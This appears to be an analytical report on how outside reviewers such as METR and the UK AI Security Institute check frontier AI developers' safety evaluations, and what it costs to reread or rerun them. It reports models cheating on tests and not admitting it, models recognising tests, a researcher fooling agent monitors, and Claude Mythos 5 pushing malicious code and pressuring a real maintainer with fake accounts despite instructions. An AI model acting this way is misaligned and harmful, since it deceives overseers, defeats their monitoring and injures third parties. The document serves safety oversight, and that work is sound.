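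According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the review team its draft report, an internal critique, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR then asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its reasoning. A model penalised in this way may learn to cheat without writing about it, which would make monitoring its reasoning less informative.

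Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's own staff looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the company's report. If they had repeated the first answer, METR would have had little means of proving it wrong.

METR had to take other answers on trust. Anthropic's case depended partly on the claim that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap from earlier models, and Anthropic supported this claim with estimates of the computing power used in training. METR saw the estimates and some of the method but could not verify them. It also had permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but had done only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR considered testing Anthropic's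 monitoring software on METR's own collection of bad behaviour, but dropped the idea after it and Anthropic's researchers concluded that the examples were a poor match for what the software was meant to detect.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that a model could learn to recognise tests, or to pursue hidden goals, without writing this down. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three and nine. Some of the published issues are new, so METR dropped or downgraded more of its original objections than the change in totals shows.

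### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

Anthropic repeated the exercise for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR read five passages that the company planned to withhold from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It also had results from its own tests of how long a task each model could complete. In those tests, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though its methods for detecting cheating were not identical for the two models.

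METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and raised two major objections. Anthropic had tested the model's behaviour in artificial scenarios without studying in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. It also had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

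Several smaller disputes ended with a message from Anthropic. In one, METR had suggested that the company read the transcripts of a test with impossible tasks to see whether the model wrote about its decisions to cheat. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR dropped the issue. An FDA reviewer with a similar question about a drug trial could usually check the data.

Anthropic also disclosed privately that its experiments on secret side tasks had methodological problems. These experiments measured how well the model could complete a suspicious task without attracting attention, and its true performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's stealth and slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes elsewhere in the report. That was a sensible reaction, but METR would have needed the records of the other experiments to check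 them for mistakes.

METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. In its review of the revised report, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. The two significant issues it removed were that Anthropic had focused on a single stage of training as the likely source of dangerous goals, and that it had not said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR also moved from mostly agreeing with the claim about training to fully agreeing with it.

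Both major objections remained, and so did METR's criticism of the survey. A company can clarify an argument in a week but needs longer to test a model's upper limits convincingly. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the first, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic changed after criticism. FDA reviewers could not make such a comparison with the two analyses of the avacopan trial.

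### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

The survey mattered even more in METR's next review, which covered Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026. The report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied primarily on the 16 employees it had asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The company reported that none believed it could.

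At first, five of the 16 (31%) answered differently. Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either been judging a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. This resembles the avacopan readjudication, in which company staff looked for mistakes only among results that could help them. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

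METR repeated Anthropic's mistake in its February and March reviews, writing that all five changed their answers. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result, given in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was 15 negative answers and one missing answer. A table of the 16 people's first and final answers would probably have revealed the gap immediately.

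METR found other faults just by reading the questionnaire. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so all 16 could have thought the chance was 40% and the result would still have been a unanimous "unlikely". Employees learned from the title and introduction that the company would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically before it could replace a researcher entirely.

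Much of the evidence behind this section was not public. METR received a supplement with an internal review of the report, details of the survey, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. METR found the report's summaries generally consistent with this material. This comparison is a useful check on whether Anthropic described its evidence fairly, but both the summaries and the supplement are the company's own accounts.

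The verdict was unusually critical. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed only because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a major field of research. A drug regulator has no record of public use when it decides whether to approve a new drug. If Opus 4.6 had been dangerous in this way, any such reports would have come too late to prevent its release.

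METR treated the miscounted answer as a significant issue in its original review. It wrote an updated version in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections, removing that issue and a minor one, but still judged the evidence inadequate.

### Transcripts from OpenAI

METR came closer to raw test evidence in a review for OpenAI. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, which anyone could download and retrain, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or computer security. OpenAI gave METR a draft paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from the same procedure applied to a different model, o4-mini.

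METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI carried out five of the urgent ones. One was to check the reliability of ProtocolQA, which tests how well models find errors in biology procedures. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. Both the numbers and the argument changed after the outside review.

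The remaining urgent recommendation was to state clearly what result would count as dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but would not show them to METR. The reviewers could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to elicit the model's abilities, but not whether the scores had crossed those thresholds. OpenAI also asked METR to delete a reference to differences between the draft and published papers, because it considers drafts confidential.

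OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it asked for a review of its experiments instead of a repeat because few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise to retrain a model for the worst case.

### Inside four companies

In February 2026, while also reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR began its own assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

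METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust. METR expected these deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) combined METR's own tests with statements from the companies. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks to study what agents could do. It also collected incidents in which agents deceived users or exceeded their instructions, drawing on public documents, its own tests and private reports from the companies. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and tried to defeat the software that monitors its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately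 if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. The best models still needed to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR thought current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

This conclusion relied partly on statements that the companies had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's first answer to a similar question in 2025 had been wrong. METR had other evidence, including tests of how well models performed when they could not write out their reasoning, but it still largely had to trust the companies about their training practices.

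The pilot's rules gave METR more independence than before but also protected the companies. The companies could not veto the public report, though they saw a draft a week before publication and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Four companies stayed in the pilot, but because a company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, readers do not know whether others started and withdrew.

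METR depends on good relationships with the companies and admits that this influenced the silent-exit rule and how readily it contested redactions. It also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards in future. These disclosures help readers interpret the report, but readers still cannot tell which company had the weakest safeguards.

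### Arguments checked, numbers accepted

The table shows how METR's evidence differed from case to case.

| Review | What developers supplied | METR's own evidence | Something METR took on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, sample test data, written answers | One staff interview and earlier tests | Estimates of computing power |
| gpt-oss, October 2025 | Draft paper, data description, another model's transcripts | No tests described | That OpenAI had set thresholds in advance |
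| Opus 4.6, February and March 2026 | Unredacted report and answers to questions | Tests of ability and cheating | What the transcripts of one test contained |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Supplement on the survey and internal monitoring | Tests of the model | Summaries of talks with five employees |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning, internal information | Benchmarks, open-ended tasks, an attack on monitors | Statements about how companies trained their models |

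METR did a lot of argument review and, in the Frontier Risk Report, substantial new testing. None of these accounts describes METR recomputing a developer's score from the individual results. It came closest to readjudication when it read OpenAI's transcripts and Anthropic's sample data, and its one staff interview was a small step towards source verification. METR may have done some recalculation without mentioning it, but it describes its procedures in enough detail that it would probably have included a systematic recomputation.

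Reviewing an argument can be very effective. The flaw in a survey whose lowest option is "<50%" is obvious from the questionnaire, and recalculating the total would not fix it. In the invented test with 40 security tasks, a reviewer of the argument would probably ask why the danger threshold was 40% and whether 40 tasks were enough. But the reviewer would learn about the broken network scanner only if the developer had noticed and mentioned it.

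Access has not improved steadily since the pilot. For METR's September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR 2026), Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access, but it based most of the assessment on information from Anthropic.

Two reviews of the same Anthropic risk report, published in August, show how much access can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version and called their work relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research, METR also received extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was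 low, but thought the models covered by the report had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The sections addressed different questions, so the extra data may not explain why only METR's review reached a finding that was awkward for Anthropic.

### Vetoes, edits and redactions

A reviewer may see the evidence but be unable to share it. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report. It could also veto METR's reviews of the sections on sabotage or misalignment and on automated research in the two 2026 risk reports that METR reviewed before November. It vetoed none of these reviews. METR reworded one minor point about Opus 4.6's training to reveal less, and said the change did not affect its main conclusions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. Under OpenAI's sample contracts, an assessor needs OpenAI's written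 approval to publish, and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential.

In its November work, as in the Opus 4.6 reviews, METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the missing material mattered. The redactions mattered a lot in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To avoid helping other developers move faster, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

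*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can read that range but cannot reconstruct most of the reasoning behind it. They are relying on a reviewer's summary instead of a developer's, which is an improvement if they trust the reviewer.

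### Whether voluntary review is enough

There is a reasonable case for relying on such reviews for now. In each of the risk report reviews described here, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk, so the errors it found did not change that conclusion. If a model is far below a dangerous level, a few wrongly graded runs are unlikely to matter. A good reviewer can still improve the argument and run independent tests without the staff and equipment needed to repeat everything.

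Sharing less also limits the damage if a reviewer is hacked. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and tried but failed to reach internal data through an exposed part of its systems in May. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but considered both incidents near misses.

The margin for error is shrinking, however. Anthropic's clearest tests can no longer measure gains in ability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Conclusions then depend more on surveys, internal monitoring and judgement, which outsiders can check only if they see the details. METR's finding about the early warning threshold also suggests that disagreements may increasingly be about the thresholds.

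In a serious disagreement, a reviewer that depends on voluntary access cannot compel the company to answer, punish a false answer or delay a release, and the company can offer less access next time. Even a company's internal safeguards may go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter's article on the Frontier Risk Report, argues that Congress should make third-party evaluation mandatory. Legal powers would help only if the regulator used them to obtain the right records.

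The voluntary system works best when a developer wants to find its own mistakes. Anthropic corrected its answer about training and disclosed the missing survey response, even though both admissions weakened its case. But safety review also has to work when a developer would rather not disclose such problems, and METR's methods offer little protection in that situation.

Developers could strengthen voluntary review without handing over every record by letting the reviewer recompute a random sample of scores from the individual results. If ten of a report's 200 scores are wrong, checking 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one error. The reviewer has to choose the sample after the developer has finalised the scores, so that the developer cannot prepare only those 20 for inspection.

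## Experiments that reread AI test records or reran the tests

METR mostly had to accept developers' scores as given. Researchers who run their own tests have every transcript and can run the model again, so their work better shows what a reviewer with full access could find.

### Reading transcripts with another model

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine AI models through nine tests of coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. This produced 21,730 runs, too many for people to read, so the team had a language model search transcripts for six kinds of behaviour, including shortcuts, failures to follow instructions and faults in the test environment. The main results of this search cover 1,634 transcripts from three of the tests, about 7.5% of all runs.

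Some scores were too high. On AssistantBench, a test of finding information on the web, some agents found the official answers online in eight cases, and others did better by guessing from common patterns than by searching. On two tests of scientific coding, some agents wrote a plausible answer directly into their programs to pass the automatic checks.

Other faults lowered scores. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer after finding the information it needed. In roughly 40% of failed tasks across the three tests, the agent ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles may not have caused all those failures, since an agent can get past a crashed browser and then fail for another reason.

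The most serious fault was in the airline customer-service test. One of its official scaffolds included real test questions among the worked examples it showed the model. The scores alone had not revealed this, and Kapoor and colleagues found it in the transcripts only after they had finished and paid for the runs. They left that scaffold's results out of their analysis.

Rereading test records gives weaker evidence about causes than rerunning the tests. Agents that checked their own work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the test. Checking may help, but better models may also check more often, or easy tasks may leave more time for checking. A reviewer could separate these explanations by rerunning the same tasks with and without an instruction to check.

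People then examined a sample of the transcripts that the language model had flagged. This measures false alarms well, but it can't show how many shortcuts the model missed. To estimate that number, the team would also have needed to read a random sample of the transcripts the model had not flagged.

### How often agents try to cheat

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its computer-security tests. Cheating meant going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules, for example by searching the internet for a solution or attacking the test software. AISI revised its automated reader several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it for missed cases by trying it on cheating that staff had already found by hand. The reader still misses some cases, so AISI treats its counts as minimums.

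Every model in the study attempted to cheat. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). If a grader had wrongly accepted all 67 runs, GPT-5.4's score would have been about 14 percentage points too high.

That is the largest effect the detected attempts could have had. The real effect was probably much smaller, because many attempts presumably failed and AISI staff read transcripts before publishing any ability score. As far as AISI knows, no successful cheating remains in its published results. AISI did not publish scores from before and after this review, so the study shows how often models try to cheat but not how often rereading changes a score. Kirgis and colleagues' review of the airline test does measure a change, but only for one test, which had unusually many faults.

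AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. A reviewer needs the record of what a model did, because its explanations can leave out the most important action.

### o3 and FrontierMath

A rerun can produce a very different score without showing that anyone misreported the first. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI had paid the research group Epoch AI to develop. In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, which solved about 10%. The best models now solve most of the problems.

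There were several known differences between the tests:

- **The model.** OpenAI staff said they had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use, so it was not the model from December.
- **The settings.** OpenAI had obtained its higher figure with a very generous allowance of computing. Epoch thought OpenAI might also have used a better scaffold.
- **The problems.** OpenAI's figure appeared to come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer set of 290.

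Chance alone is a poor explanation for the 15-point gap. If the two sets of problems were equally hard, the gap would be about four times the standard error, the typical size of a random difference between such scores. But Epoch's test differed from OpenAI's in at least three ways, so we can't tell from the two totals how much each difference contributed.

OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch later obtained. This weakens the case that the company invented or concealed a result, but a customer who remembered only the 25% would have expected too much of the product. With OpenAI's transcripts, a reviewer could have checked the original grading and compared scores on problems that appeared in both sets. To isolate the effect of the model version, someone would have needed to run the December model and the released one on the same problems with the same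 settings.

### Raising the limit on computing

AISI has since measured how much the computing allowance matters. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models a far larger allowance of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, than most published tests do. When a run became too long for the model to handle, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs the software reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer was saved.

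The table gives the average gain between the usual limit and the raised one. Where published limits vary, it uses the highest.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
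| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, and some may have been in newer models' training data. The figure still suggests that computing could account for a good part of a gap like the one for o3, but McFadyen and colleagues did not test o3 on FrontierMath.

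The gains in software are small partly because testers already use high token limits. UK AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software tests when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely moved even when the limit rose more than 600-fold. A reviewer therefore can't correct a low score by adding a standard allowance for insufficient computing.

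McFadyen and colleagues scored generously, counting a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. When they counted only the first or last answer in those runs, success rates fell on most of the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each was right, and 9.3 when it did not. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack has worked, but less so for someone asking a difficult factual question.

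Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or made it worse in 21 of 36 comparisons. Their experiment differed from AISI's, so the results don't necessarily conflict. They changed how much a model reasoned within an otherwise ordinary test, while AISI let models keep working after a failure. For Anthropic's models, the higher setting was 4,096 tokens, compared with millions in AISI's runs.

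The gains on computer security tasks matter more for safety. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. All ten models in the later AISI paper were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are minimums.

In the invented test of 40 security tasks, the model scored 15 after the reviewer repaired the network scanner. Solving another 8% of the tasks, or about three, would raise the score to 18 (45%), above the developer's danger threshold of 40%. The developer's original score of 12 could have been an accurate count.

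UK AISI also estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this length rises from roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. For models released over the past year, the upward trend is about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

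Some checks of this kind can be done without a rerun. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score, so they could work out what the score would have been at any lower token limit. A regulator could do the same with a developer's logs and see whether the score was still rising when the runs stopped. If it was, only new, longer runs would show where it levels off.

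### The July incident

AISI both reread old records and reran tests after one of its own tests went wrong. It was testing models with open internet access and some safety filters turned off, and on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). AISI then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

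The transcript showed what Mythos 5 did, but not why. The model called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. A reader could reasonably have concluded that this was an honest mistake and that the model would have stopped if it had known they were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation on behalf of AISI. They took a summary of the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they gave it the same information and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

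With about four additions, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and outside the rules more often than not. It still kept attacking in the resumed task, including in every observed run with 16 additions. An honest mistake is therefore a poor explanation of the evidence, at least for the replays. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%). The instruction greatly reduced the attacks, but an agent that disobeys it about one time in eight is not safe to leave unsupervised.

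Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and actions was clear for just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it continue the task. They listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model they compared, and all of them supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. This pattern is hard to explain as random error. But the researchers themselves decided which arguments were invalid, and they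 acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence of what in the training caused the behaviour.

The same bad arguments may also mislead an automated reader. Anthropic had earlier examined separate incidents in its own testing, in which a setup mistake connected models to the internet after staff had told them they were offline (Anthropic). According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that its monitoring software would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of those incidents, because the model's written reasoning made it look justified.

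### From one incident to a hundred scenarios

Replaying a single event can't show how common the behaviour is, so AISI created 100 simulated security exercises in which a model could attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1% for the other four models.

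Three of those four, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, had attacked frequently in replays of the July incident. The experiments did not measure exactly the same thing, because the replays began after Mythos 5 had already prepared an attack, while the exercises began with a summary of failed attempts and left the model to choose its own approach. Still, the contrast is a reason not to rely on either experiment alone, since a model can look safe across many scenarios and behave badly in a particular one.

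The models' stated reasons for not attacking also differed. Claude Opus 5's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, so its attack rate of zero might rise if an attack were easier.

Another weakness of the simulations is that models may notice them. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% is difficult to apply to real systems. Suspicion can also make a model look safer. The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs.

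### Two examinations of the same event

Anthropic assessed the incident separately and judged that Mythos 5 had engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty (Arghire, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, 2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). AISI says it cannot tell from its results which explanation is correct.

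AISI and Anthropic's agreement about what happened is strong evidence, because a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts. It carries less weight than agreement between independent investigators would, since the two teams worked closely and discussed their findings. Each also had a stake in the findings, because AISI had run a test that reached real people and Anthropic had built the model. AISI is giving METR the transcripts so that METR can do its own review.

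More rereading is unlikely to resolve the disagreement over the newer models, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may never write that suspicion down. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic. If the newer models then stopped suspecting a test, their conduct could be compared with Mythos 5's. Anthropic could also compare versions of a model trained with and without the changes it believes caused the difference. AISI could not make that comparison with transcripts alone, because it lacks detailed information about how Anthropic trains its models.

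## What reproducing a developer's AI tests would cost

The fullest public accounts of the cost of testing AI agents come from one academic leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on the 21,730 runs they later searched for shortcuts, or $1.84 per run. That paid for one attempt at each task by each combination of model and scaffold they tried. After the leaderboard had grown, Ndzomga (2026) added up its costs in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* and got about $46,000 for 242 complete tests, an average of $190 each.

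Costs vary widely around the averages. On a software repair test, one task cost between $0.08 and $32, depending mostly on the model's price and the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on a web-browsing test because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

The most quoted single figure is $2,829, the cost of running OpenAI's o3 on GAIA, a 165-question test of general assistance. *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, the leaderboard's results page for the model, shows that this run used a general-purpose scaffold, cost about $17 per question, and got 28.5% right. With a scaffold designed for research, the same model got 32.7% right for $136, so the worse result cost 21 times as much. On the software repair test, o3 solved 46% of tasks for $483 with one scaffold and none for $586 with another. A reviewer who used only the second scaffold would have paid more and could have wrongly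 concluded that o3 was unable to do the tasks.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a larger cost spread, 33-fold on identical tasks, from a $22,000 set of tests by Exgentic. It attributes the spread mainly to the scaffold. The o3 figures are easier to check because the leaderboard lists both prices.

Security tests with generous computing limits cost more per run, but the cost is still modest. When AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens on a task, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Its partner Irregular, which limited the number of steps instead, paid from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

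### Repeated runs and shorter tests

A single attempt at each task is weak evidence of how reliably a model succeeds. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that performance on a customer-service test can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times in a row. It calculates that repeating the leaderboard's $40,000 of runs eight times would cost about $320,000, though nobody has paid for this. By the same calculation, the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench, where it tries to replicate 20 research papers, would rise from about $9,500 to more than $75,000.

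Reviewers can save money by running fewer tasks if they only need to know which agent is better. Ndzomga kept the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. With the best selection method for each test, about 90% of pairs of agents stayed in the right order even when the scaffold was new. Short tests were less reliable for predicting the scores themselves. The best ones accounted for about 90% of the variation in full scores with familiar scaffolds, but 65% with new ones.

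A safety reviewer usually needs to know a model's score, such as whether it solves 40% of a set of security tasks, and its rank doesn't show that. Ndzomga's method also drops the tasks that almost every earlier agent failed, which are the ones where a model with a new dangerous ability would stand out. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute ability and recommends full tests after a big jump in capability.

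Running more tasks can also be a poor use of money. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how well rankings would hold up under different test conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for a fixed pairing of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the model alone. Because the tests used so few scaffolds, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the model-only figure by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks across several tests raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These results are about rankings, but they suggest that a reviewer who wants to know what a model could do when other people use it should pay for a second and third scaffold before more tasks.

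### A budget for one model release

Suppose a developer supports its safety claims with ten tests of 40 tasks each, including the security test from earlier examples. The developer runs each task five times, as AISI does, producing 2,000 transcripts. The reviewer could only reread the transcripts, reread them and rerun a quarter of the tasks, or reread them and rerun every task at high computing limits with three scaffolds.

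| | Reread transcripts | Reread, and rerun a sample | Reread, and rerun everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| New runs | None | 100 tasks × 5 attempts = 500 | 400 tasks × 5 attempts × 3 scaffolds = 6,000 |
| Computing, at $10 per run | $0 | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Automated reading, at $5 per transcript | 2,000 transcripts: $10,000 | 2,500 transcripts: $12,500 | 8,000 transcripts: $40,000 |
| Staff, at $100 per hour | 400 hours: $40,000 | 1,050 hours: $105,000 | 2,600 hours: $260,000 |
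| Total | $50,000 | $122,500 | $360,000 |

The $10 per run is AISI's average. The $5 would cover the cost of having a language model read a million tokens at $5 per million. People also read one transcript in five, at half an hour each. Setting up a test takes 40 hours for each scaffold, in line with Kapoor and colleagues' remark that a single test could take a person-week before they built shared software. Recalculating the scores takes 200 hours, analysing the results takes 400, and writing the report takes 600. The reading times, analysis times and hourly rate are guesses, and an agency should replace them with its own figures.

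On these assumptions, people account for at least 70% of the cost at every level. Rerunning only a sample costs about a third as much as the full exercise but is less precise. If the model solves 30% of the 100 sampled tasks, the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way, compared with four or five for all 400. The sample is precise enough to expose a badly broken test but not to settle a close result.

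The next table changes one assumption at a time in the most expensive option.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| None | $360,000 |
| Ten attempts per task instead of five | $510,000 |
| Staff cost $200 per hour | $620,000 |
| Every run costs $60, AISI's upper limit | $660,000 |
| Every run costs $750 | $4.8 million |

The total depends most on the price of a run. The $750 figure is the price of 50 million tokens at Claude Opus 4.1's rate of $15 per million input tokens. This is pessimistic, since many runs finish early and companies charge much less for text that a model has recently processed. But newer models might use far more tokens. UK AISI estimates that tasks that take a person a week need billions of tokens, and a recent model used up to a billion on one test. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a billion-token run would cost $1,200 and 6,000 of them would cost $7.2 million, so a sensible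 reviewer would save such runs for the few hardest tasks.

Falling prices may not make a rerun cheaper, because a regulator has to test the best models when they are new. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. If AISI's $10 rose at those rates for a year, the full rerun would cost between $480,000 and $1.4 million. The study used science and mathematics questions and a software test, so the trend for security tasks could differ.

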